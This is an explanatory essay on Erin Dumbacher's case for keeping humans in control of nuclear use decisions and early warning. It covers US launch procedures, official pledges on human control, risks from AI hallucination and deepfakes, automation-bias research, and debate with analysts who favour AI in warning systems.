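# Erin Dumbacher's case for keeping humans in control of nuclear use decisions

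## Erin Dumbacher and the steps of a nuclear launch decision

Erin D. Dumbacher, Stanton nuclear security senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, holds that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. She also holds that humans must control early warning (the satellites, radars and staff that detect a missile launch and judge whether it is real). In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) wrote that the US government must keep humans in control of its warning systems until engineers can prevent problems such as hallucination (a language model producing false statements) and spoofing (an adversary feeding a system false signals). She asked the same of other nuclear weapons states.

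Most of the work behind a launch decision happens before the president hears of it.

### From detection to launch

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes roughly thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the continental United States. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for CFR, Dumbacher described what the US government would try to do in that time.

The process begins with detection. Satellites use infrared sensors to detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground stations process the signals. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) noted that existing warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches.

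Staff then check the alarm against other sources. Satellites detect heat and radar detects the missile itself, so the same fault will not usually cause a false alarm in both. If the other sources confirm the alarm, staff pass their assessment up the national command structure, and senior officers and officials confer with the president. Dumbacher expects detection, checking and reporting to take minutes.

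The president then chooses whether and when to retaliate. The options are attack plans drawn up in advance by US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. A launch order goes to commanders in the field as an Emergency Action Message, and the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers carry it out. They must obey every legal order, and crews can fire the ground-based missiles within minutes.

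All of this has to fit into the same half hour. The longer staff take to confirm an attack, the less time the president has to decide, and the order must still reach the crews before the incoming warheads land. In Dumbacher's account, the president has "only a few moments".

That time limit applies only when missiles are on their way. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, pointed out that in other crises leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. A president who decided to strike first would not have to act before an incoming missile arrived.

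### Sole authority and launch on warning

The president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, without consulting Congress or anyone else. President Truman put this into practice at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do, and several later safeguards had a similar purpose. Since the 1960s the military has used permissive action links, coded devices that someone must activate before a weapon can fire. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, also lists the two-person rule on its page *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. Under that rule, no single person has the operational ability to launch or detonate a weapon.

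These measures stop a rogue officer or a thief, but not a president who gives a valid order because of a false alarm, since that launch is authorised. The two-person rule applies only to the people who carry out the order. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to strike first, but these proposals have had little support so far.

Time is short because of a posture called launch on warning, in which US forces stand ready to fire once they detect an incoming attack, before it lands. The posture exists mainly because of the ICBMs. Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, described them as the most responsive part of the US arsenal and the part most vulnerable to a first strike. A president who waits may lose them. Submarines are much harder to find and destroy, so defenders of the current posture say no president has to hurry.

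Critics call the posture "hair-trigger" alert. Strategic Command rejects the label, according to an NTI piece on presidential decision time. The George W. Bush administration also rejected it in its 2002 review of nuclear policy, citing rigorous safeguards. A brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) raised a related concern that a system designed for fast execution may leave too little room for deliberation.

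Although nuclear forces are ready to launch, current policy lets the president "ride out" an attack, which means absorbing the strike and then retaliating with the forces that survive. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Riding out an attack gives the president and advisers time to understand events, and it avoids retaliation over a false alarm. If the alarm is real, the damage is catastrophic. Policy doesn't guarantee that a president would choose to wait while advisers report warheads perhaps twenty minutes away, so the quality of the warning matters a good deal.

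### Humans in, on and out of the loop

In 1983 a Soviet early warning system falsely showed a US nuclear strike heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the supervisor on duty, judged the alarm false. If he had not, Dumbacher wrote, Soviet leaders would have had reason to fire nuclear weapons at the United States.

Petrov did not have the power to launch anything. He worked at the checking stage and stopped the error there. One case is not enough to estimate how often people catch false alarms, and a different supervisor might have believed the screen. But it shows that the person who matters most may be someone well below the national leader.

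Writers on automation use three phrases for the human's role in such a system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts by itself. Applied to early warning, "in the loop" would mean that an alarm goes no further until an officer confirms it, while "on the loop" would mean that software forwards the alarm and the officer can call it back, though a few minutes may be too little time to do so.

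According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, a human "in the loop" in nuclear policy has traditionally meant a person who verifies and analyses what the command systems report, deals with technical problems as they come up, and makes the launch decision. Petrov was in the loop in this older sense, which covers more than the launch order.

Few people argue for removing humans from nuclear use decisions altogether. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* judged fully autonomous nuclear weapons systems "not terribly likely" and called a promise against them easy to make. The harder disagreements are about the systems and procedures surrounding the decision.

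In his 2025 article, Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained two terms from US doctrine. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise that authority.

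NC2 has five functions:

- force management, which covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces;
- planning for the use of weapons;
- situation monitoring, which means collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events;
- decision-making, which includes review and consultation;
- force direction, which puts decisions into effect, including decisions to stop.

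The nuclear use decision, meaning the decision to fire nuclear weapons or to stop firing them, belongs to only one of these functions. A rule that reserves it for humans could still let software do much of the monitoring and planning that comes before. NC3 is also very large, with more than 100 separate systems owned by the Air Force alone. Shanahan added that many conventional sensors and networks feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise.

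### Dumbacher's work and the 2020 modernisation report

Dumbacher came to this question through technology policy. At the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), she studied digital tools and automation in the US nuclear arsenal. She then became director for strategic policy analysis at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in start-ups for US intelligence agencies, and advised policymakers on using technology from venture-backed companies. As an international affairs fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), she next worked at the Pentagon as principal force development adviser for nuclear weapons, space and non-kinetic capabilities. There, according to CFR's biography, *Erin D. Dumbacher*, she drafted the commitment on AI and nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. She has since returned to CFR as a senior fellow.

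The NTI report remains her most detailed work on the hardware and software involved. She wrote it with Page O. Stoutland, then NTI's vice president for scientific and technical affairs, and NTI published it in November 2020. (CFR gives the title as *U.S. Nuclear Modernization: Security & Policy Implications of Integrating Digital Technology*.) The United States was beginning its first major upgrade of its nuclear forces in nearly forty years, and Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted to know how much of the new equipment would be digital or automated. They interviewed 17 experts and read public documents, including the budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021, but used no classified material.

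Of the 46 programmes in Dumbacher and Stoutland's sample, 41 were to gain new or upgraded digital components. Eleven were to gain automation or machine learning: five of the Navy's eight, four of the Air Force's 25, two of the Space Force's six and none of the Energy Department's seven. They found no sign that the United States was considering a "Dead Hand", a system that would launch nuclear weapons without a human decision.

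The eleven programmes differ so much that their total is a poor measure of danger. One was an automatic switch for backup power at Minuteman missile sites, and its failure could strain equipment but would not affect the launch controls. Another was Strategic Command's planning network, which develops and displays targeting plans. The authors wrote that humans seemed to remain in the loop there, though the tool is close to the decision itself. Early warning was among the riskier uses. A new ground system called FORGE was to use machine learning to process data from the next generation of warning satellites, drawing on more kinds of sensor than the old system could.

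Supporters of FORGE said that faster processing would give the president more time to decide. Dumbacher and Stoutland took that benefit seriously and accepted that AI could make warning data more reliable in general, but they worried about the exceptions. Small changes in the input can make a machine learning system misclassify it, and a system that works in one environment may fail in another. An adversary can also craft data to deceive the system. Engineers often cannot tell why a system reached a given result, and Dumbacher and Stoutland warned that a false alarm nobody could explain "could be catastrophic". Staff would have thirty minutes, and in practice far fewer, which is not enough time to examine the software and find the cause.

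Their evidence has limits. Budget requests record what the services planned to buy, not what they later put into use. Many NC3 programmes were not listed separately in the data, so the count is weakest in the area closest to the launch decision. Their chart of which uses carry more risk is illustrative and based on judgement.

In 2020, Dumbacher and Stoutland found machine learning in plans for early warning systems, which they counted as part of NC3. This conflicts with Shanahan's 2025 statement that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems, though Shanahan may have meant something narrower by "directly". In her later CFR explainer, Dumbacher writes that most of the upgrades replace analogue parts with digital ones and need not involve machine learning. She sees likely exceptions in nuclear planning, the integration of intelligence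 data, and early warning, all of which shape what a president learns before deciding.

The report made three recommendations. Programme managers should give digital security and reliability the same priority as cost, schedule and performance, with independent tests before any system enters service. The Pentagon should add tests for digital systems in the nuclear arsenal, because its existing procedures were insufficient, and should seriously consider an alternative where a system falls short. Policymakers should ask whether the new technology requires changes to nuclear policy and posture. On this last point, the report raised a question that Dumbacher would return to: if machine learning interprets the raw sensor data, at what point should a human verify the result?

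### The failsafe review

Congress took up part of this concern in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, which became law on 27 December 2021. The Act required the secretary of defense to charter an independent advisory committee to review the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and the systems connected with them, such as NC3 and attack warning. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes the aim as finding better safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning of attack, a danger that permissive action links cannot address.

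According to CFR's biography, Dumbacher's report "led to" this requirement. But NTI says its co-chairs, former senator Sam Nunn and former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, had pressed for a review since early 2020, some months before the report came out. The report probably strengthened an existing campaign.

The model was a review from the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead a committee on the nuclear command system. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), its central task was to ensure that an authorised order would be carried out reliably and on time, and to guard against unauthorised use. Large parts of the review are still classified, but NTI credits it with improvements the government later made.

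The new committee finished its work in 2024 and briefed Congress. NTI's account of the outcome includes none of the committee's findings, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the committee considered where a human should check a machine's warning. Since 2023, NTI has encouraged other nuclear-armed states to hold similar reviews, which each state can do on its own, without a treaty. Chinese, Indian, Pakistani, French and British specialists and officials have attended its workshops on the subject.

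## Official promises of human control up to November 2024

In 2021, the year Congress ordered the failsafe review, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked the US government to state publicly that decisions to authorise nuclear use "must only be made by humans, not by an AI-enabled or autonomous system". The request appeared in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's final report. The commission wanted the statement included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, and wanted the United States to press Russia and China to make similar statements.

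The promise would not have changed US practice, since only the president could already authorise nuclear use. The commission wanted it to influence rival governments, which would have less reason to fear a surprise strike begun by a machine and might promise the same in return. It conceded that nobody could verify such pledges, but argued that they could still help with a prisoner's dilemma in which every state is safer if none automates its command system, yet each is tempted to automate if it expects the others to. This argument relies on each state having confidence in the others, but a promise that nobody can check gives little confidence to a government that is already suspicious. A pledge would also do little to deter leaders who, as the commission noted, might automate because they trust machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order.

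The commission wrote in a footnote that AI should help with early warning by detecting launches and comparing data from several sensors, which might eliminate some false alarms.

### The promises of 2022

Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, said in ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI* that defence officials found the promise strange when he suggested it in mid-2021. He thinks it got into the Nuclear Posture Review almost because they "had bigger fish to fry".

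The British government published its promise first. Its Defence AI Strategy came out on 15 June 2022, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). In the strategy, the Ministry of Defence promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The ministry thought AI might speed up escalation but might also help leaders make better-informed decisions. It encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

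Within weeks, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a broader promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They submitted this working paper, dated 29 July, to the August review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in New York. In it, they promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, which they described as long-standing policy. The paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies equally to older kinds of automation.

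In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), released on 27 October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) records that the Pentagon published its review in the same document as the National Defense Strategy, which is why Dumbacher cites the strategy.

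That sentence ends a paragraph about unintended escalation. The paragraph begins with safeguards against accidental launch, then turns to the sensors that detect an attack and the time they give the president to think, so "informing" very probably includes early warning.

Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior arms control official on President Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Britain and France adopted versions of the US commitment later in 2022. But the joint working paper made the broad promise public first, although the Pentagon may have settled its wording well before October.

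### The approach to China

Neither Russia nor China had made a matching promise by the spring of 2024, and on 2 May Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, called on both to make one. Fox News quoted him as saying the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI". According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. insists on human control of nuclear weapons* (2024), he added that such a statement would be very welcome from the P5, the five nuclear weapons states that the NPT recognises. Dean spoke only of the decision itself, which is less than the three Western governments had promised in 2022.

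US and Chinese officials met in Geneva later that month to discuss the risks of AI. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Keaten (2024) in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* that agreeing on human control of nuclear weapons seemed "a low bar to clear".

On 24 June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that he said China did not accept the US position and, during the Geneva talks, had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. The newspaper paraphrased his account of China's refusal and quoted him directly only on the US view that autonomous systems should not get "near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon".

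It is also unclear what China refused. The Washington Times wrote that the United States wanted a commitment to keep humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control, which covers much more than the launch decision. If Chinese officials rejected that broader request, they could have accepted a narrower one in November without changing their position.

China's response to another text that year fits this reading. At a summit on military AI in South Korea, governments produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the broad wording of the 2022 working paper. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. At a White House briefing in November, a reporter said that China had refused to sign, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, did not dispute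 this.

Chinese specialists had been more open to the idea in unofficial talks. Brookings (2025), a US think tank that brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security, said both groups wanted to keep humans in control of launch decisions. The experts struggled at first because they had no common definitions, and in August 2024 they published a glossary. Brookings did not show that these talks persuaded either government.

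### The Biden–Xi statement

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need" for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". They did not sign a joint text, so the statement exists only in the summaries, or readouts, that each government published.

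The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) contains almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but says the presidents "stressed" the need for human control instead of affirming it, and leaves out military AI. A few hours later the ministry published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed", includes military AI and lists both points among the meeting's "common understandings". All three accounts mention human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

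In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement and that "you need to start somewhere". He did not believe anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. The longer-term danger he described was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. When reporters asked whether China had changed its position, he said only that the presidents had not reached an agreement at their meeting a year earlier and now they had.

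Vaddi, who had worked on the issue in the same administration, was more reserved. He told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, though getting the same sentence into two readouts was a win by the standards of US–Chinese arms control. McGuire pointed out that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

### What the promises would forbid

Suppose a warning radar detects an object high over the Arctic. Software compares the object's speed and path with those of known objects and classifies it as a satellite, debris or an incoming warhead. How much each promise restricts this software depends on what happens after it reports a warhead.

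Letting the software launch missiles in response would break every one of these promises. Under the Biden–Xi statement a human has to make the decision, and under the British strategy political leaders have to control the weapons.

The promises differ on whether software may send a warning of incoming warheads straight to the president's advisers, without an officer checking it, if the president then decides what to do. The Biden–Xi statement permits this, because a human still makes the decision. The British strategy most likely does too, since it allows AI in strategic systems as long as political control remains. The US review suggests that a human should be in the loop before the warning goes further, because such a warning is critical to "informing" a president. The joint working paper is less clear, since "human control and involvement" might include an officer who watches the software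 and can withdraw a warning after it has gone out.

The software is compatible with all of the promises if an officer has to confirm the warning before it goes any further. The broad wording of 2022 does not ban AI from early warning. McGuire told ChinaTalk that people sometimes summarise the policy as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be very useful for detecting attacks. But the 2022 wording sets no minimum time for the officer to decide and doesn't require the officer to see any evidence besides the software's answer, so giving an officer twenty seconds and only the word "warhead" on a screen would arguably satisfy it.

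The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop", which the Arms Control Association traces to 2012, describes weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise targets. A radar does not select targets, so officials would have to decide what the phrase means for a warning system. They would also have to decide which actions are "critical".

The promises also differ in what they require after the president's decision. The joint working paper and the US review cover "executing" that decision, while the British strategy and the Biden–Xi statement do not mention this step. Vaddi described a possible future where a president approves a general plan and autonomous weapons already in the region carry out the individual strikes. He said no US nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy now. Using such weapons would comply with the Biden–Xi statement if a human made the original decision,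 but it would be hard to reconcile with the US review. The review also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which the Biden–Xi statement does not mention.

The narrow wording, "human control over the decision", does not clearly rule out a system like the Soviet "Dead Hand", which The Washington Times described as able to launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead or incapacitated. A government with such a system could argue that a human made the decision in advance by switching it on. The US review would rule out such a system because it also requires a human in the loop when the order is carried out.

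### Legal standing

None of these texts is a treaty, and none gives one state a way to verify that another is keeping its promises. The commission's text was advice, and the working paper was a submission to a conference. The British strategy and the US review are national policy documents, which later governments can replace. The Biden–Xi statement is a sentence in the two governments' accounts of a meeting. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it out.

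Sullivan placed the statement under nuclear risk reduction, which he described as practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which he said deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. Satellite images can show other countries how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer or a program approved a warning. Vaddi called the use of AI in each country's military "a well-kept secret". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had considered arms control for AI-enabled weapons technically unverifiable at the time, so it recommended research on ways to show that such a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive details.

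A promise without checks can still have some effect. Officials can cite it when they object to a new automated system, and a government that openly breaks it will suffer diplomatically. That effect is weaker for the Biden–Xi statement than for the working paper and the US review because, by Sullivan's account, nobody was close to doing what the statement forbids.

### Dumbacher's assessment

Dumbacher views the policy favourably. In her explainer on launch authority, she wrote that US policy prevents the government from handing the decision to machines. She called this a "safeguard" which "ensures that only humans can make the decision to use nuclear weapons", and said that Biden and Xi had "echoed" it in 2024. In her view, the president remains the final check on the military, the intelligence agencies and the machines that support them.

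"Ensures" is too strong. A policy can forbid officials to build an automatic launch system, but the design of the equipment and the procedures its crews follow are what prevent a machine from launching. Dumbacher also calls the Biden–Xi statement an agreement, as Sullivan did but Vaddi would not. "Echoed" is also inexact, because the statement repeats only part of what the United States had promised in 2022.

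She is also judging a text she helped write, and says she was "fortunate to work on the specifics of that commitment". Neither she nor the Council on Foreign Relations says which words were hers, or whether US negotiators asked for the broader wording and failed to get it. Her role gives her direct knowledge of the text and a reason to think well of it.

Dumbacher does not discuss the British and French declarations in the explainer or in her *Foreign Affairs* essay, and there is no known assessment of them by her elsewhere. The joint working paper is closer to her position than the Biden–Xi statement is, because it extends human control to the information leaders receive, but her view of the paper is not known.

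## Why Dumbacher says human control must begin before the launch order

In her *Foreign Affairs* essay of 29 December 2025, Dumbacher accepts that US policy keeps machines from making the launch decision, but argues that AI could still lead to nuclear war by giving the people who decide a false picture of events. In her CFR explainer, she likewise calls inaccurate information the "key AI risk to nuclear systems".

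### How false information could reach a president

False information could start inside the warning system. Software that interprets satellite and radar data might hallucinate an attack or be spoofed into reporting one. Software that sorts radar tracks would probably not be a language model, and its mistake would be an ordinary false alarm, but the officer on duty would be in the same position as Petrov in 1983.

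Dumbacher expects such errors because engineers have so little data to train the software on. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a model would have to learn from missile tests, space-tracking data and synthetic data, meaning invented records of attacks. Test flights and space launches provide many real examples of rockets, which should help a model recognise a launch. But they include no large nuclear attacks, so engineers have much less data for training a model to interpret a group of launches.

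Officers are supposed to catch the errors, but Dumbacher argues that they might not, because they often cannot see why an AI system reached its conclusion and because people tend to defer to machines. She writes that without training and procedures that account for AI's weaknesses, White House advisers might assume its output is accurate, or at least take it seriously.

Deepfakes (video, images or audio altered or generated with AI to pass as real) can reach a leader without going through the warning system. Dumbacher cites a 2022 deepfake in which President Zelensky seemed to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and one from 2023 that led people to believe President Putin had declared a full mobilisation. She notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Deepfakes could also mislead the staff who check an alarm, because those staff may look at foreign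 leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news for context.

Dumbacher cites no case in which a deepfake affected a nuclear decision. A fake video cannot produce a radar echo or the heat of a rocket engine, so it could not set off a missile warning by itself. A deepfake is more dangerous when combined with a real event that is hard to interpret. In her examples, a US leader who has seen a deepfake mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on US allies.

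Dumbacher's argument is strongest when missiles seem to be on their way, because there is little time to check the evidence. It is weaker for a first strike, when analysts with a day to spare could probably trace a video or examine a suspicious radar track, although nothing obliges a president to use the extra time that way.

### What Dumbacher would exclude and allow

Dumbacher writes that early warning and command and control should be "off-limits for AI", because the risks of hallucination and spoofing outweigh the benefits. She argues that AI tools should not replace the operators who report incoming missiles, and that confirming a launch from satellite or radar data should stay "only partially automated". Within NC3, she would allow AI and automation in cybersecurity, business processes and analytics, and simple tasks such as switching on backup power, one of the eleven programmes in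 her 2020 report.

These rules are not fully consistent. Confirming a launch is part of early warning, so if confirmation may be partly automated, early warning cannot be entirely off-limits to automation. Dumbacher most likely means that software may process and compare the data while a person makes each report.

The boundary with ordinary intelligence work is also hard to draw. Dumbacher thinks AI could help analysts spot day-to-day changes in pictures of bombers on an airfield. If those bombers carry nuclear weapons, an analyst would report their disappearance in a nuclear crisis. She asks for a higher standard of human control over "each element" of nuclear warning and intelligence technology than the Pentagon sets for autonomous drones, but she does not say whether that standard would cover the bomber pictures.

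Dumbacher does not make clear whether the exclusion is permanent. "Off-limits" sounds permanent, but elsewhere in the essay she asks for human control of early warning only "until engineers can prevent" hallucination and spoofing. In her explainer, she would also let the Pentagon add advanced systems where they bring "important benefits for stability and reassurance".

Dumbacher's reasoning better fits a temporary exclusion of AI from early warning than a permanent one. She excludes AI because its risks are greater than its benefits, and that balance can change. But her condition for allowing it would be very hard to meet, because she calls the faults "inherent to AI" and better engineering cannot supply records of real nuclear attacks. Taken literally, "until" also implies that humans could one day give up control of early warning, which she never says she wants. She sets no such time limit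 on her demand that humans make the nuclear use decision.

### How often an alarm would be real

Dumbacher gives no figures for how reliable a warning system would need to be. The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculation is not hers.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over 100 million days, the detector would catch 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Attacks are so rare that only about 1% of the alarms would be real, even though the detector is very accurate.

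A second detector of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would repeat only one of the 10,000 false alarms, while both detectors would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks. When both give an alarm, it is real about 99% of the time. But requiring both alarms means missing about two attacks in 100 instead of one.

The improvement depends on the two detectors' errors being independent. If the new detector makes the same mistakes as the old one, it repeats all 10,000 false alarms, and an alarm from both is still real only about 1% of the time. Even if the new detector repeats only one in 100 of the false alarms, an alarm from both is real about 50% of the time instead of 99%.

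Where AI is used in the system therefore matters. Satellites and radar usually make different errors, but a single model that interprets data from both could introduce the same error into both readings. Staff would then see two sources agree, even though the sources were no longer independent.

A similar failure happened without AI in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to see that the attack was not real.

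A deepfake could also do harm without affecting a sensor. Suppose a fake video persuades an adviser that war is close and that the chance of an attack today is one in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, the adviser would judge an alarm from a single detector about 91% likely to be real. If the true chance is still one in a million, the alarm is about 99% likely to be false.

### Evidence on whether people check the machine

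Dumbacher writes that, according to research, people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to it, even on national security. She doesn't name the research in the text, but her description closely matches an experiment in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice could be right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

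People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. In the raw data, the rate peaked near the average level of background, which fits Dumbacher's description.

But "tend to defer" is too strong, because even at the peak, participants kept their own answer three times out of four. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right and participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. They also deferred to human advisers, and when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, they changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI.

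The participants were members of the public, but warning officers are trained for their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The rates were about 8% and 18% in the analysis that counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

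This suggests that training may reduce automation bias, though the study did not test training directly. The two surveys were three years apart, and cadets in an online exercise may behave differently from officers who see a missile warning on a night shift. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no alert, which in early warning would mean missing an attack.

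Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and people can do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Dumbacher's essay includes Petrov, who was right to doubt the machine, but no case in which people wrongly overruled one.

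Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that supports her more strongly. It found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a warning system had been right for years, people might therefore scrutinize it less when it made a mistake.

### NTI's interviews

A month before Dumbacher's essay, her former employer NTI published *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which raised a similar concern. The report's team interviewed 32 senior experts on nuclear security and technology. The project grew out of discussions among NTI's science advisers, who worried that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient" if technology makes the human's information unreliable.

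Several interviewees feared that an adversary could target everything a president sees and hears, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". False information might make a president retaliate by mistake, doubt a real attack, or doubt that US forces could respond. One interviewee described deepfakes of people the president trusts. Another worried about briefings written by language models, because readers might assume from a polished document that staff had thought carefully about its contents when they had not.

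They also saw a threat to the people who run the nuclear forces. Phones and apps leave data that an adversary can buy or steal. The adversary can then use it to send officers tailored messages meant to deceive, distract or blackmail them. Dumbacher's essay is mostly about leaders and their advisers, but this risk applies equally to the officer who checks an alarm.

The interviews do not support a ban on AI in early warning. Interviewees often said that more sensors and better analysis could reduce false alarms and give leaders more confidence in real ones. Shaw and colleagues, like Dumbacher, said this would require synthetic data, and one interviewee urged great care in creating and testing the data. The report also proposed a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would vote on whether an attack was under way. As the false-alarm example shows, the vote helps only if the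 models make different mistakes, which they might not do if they were trained on the same synthetic attacks.

The report describes a range of opinions rather than a consensus. It usually refers to "several" or "multiple" interviewees without giving numbers, so it is better evidence of what experts worry about than of how many agree.

### The case for AI in early warning

Chris McGuire, also at CFR, disagrees with Dumbacher most directly. In his ChinaTalk interview, he wanted AI everywhere in NC3 except the launch decision. He also doubted that misinformation poses a special nuclear problem, since AI can help people identify fakes too. In the same interview, Pranay Vaddi said faster detection might give a president more time and better information. Vaddi also thought that modern safeguards had made false alarms much less likely and that the system no longer relies on one person to stop a mistake.

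Dumbacher is not known to have replied to McGuire, but her essay suggests a reply. A tool that detects fakes is useful only if someone runs it before the president believes the video, and the fakes it misses are likely to be the most convincing. The time it saves helps only if someone uses it to check the result.

McGuire's case is strongest if AI is added to the existing checks. In the false-alarm example, an independent detector raised the share of alarms that were real from 1% to 99%, and that detector could be an AI system. Dumbacher's warning about replacing trained staff doesn't apply to such a system, but her statement that early warning is off-limits to AI would rule it out. She does not explain why adding an AI check while keeping the human ones would make warning worse. One possible reason is that officials who trust the AI check could later cut the staff.

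Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, would judge each use separately. He considers a use less risky if:

- mistakes have minor consequences;
- companies are already developing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can compare it with a known right answer;
- the rest of the system can work without it;
- there is a way to limit the damage if it fails.

Early warning does badly on several of these because a mistake could be catastrophic, people have only minutes to review a warning, and there are no real attacks to test the system on. Whether the system could work without the AI depends on its design, and a president can limit the damage from a false alarm by waiting out the reported attack. Lin still lists combining sensor data to detect an airborne attack among the uses of AI that might help. He also thinks AI could help by flagging concerns about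 people with access to nuclear weapons for a human to review, a use that is not on Dumbacher's list.

Lin supports her main point, however. He describes a fully automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation for the national leader. It would technically keep a human in the loop, he writes, but the leader would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. He adds that the danger depends on a country's forces as well as its software, since a false alarm would be less dangerous for a country without vulnerable land-based missiles.

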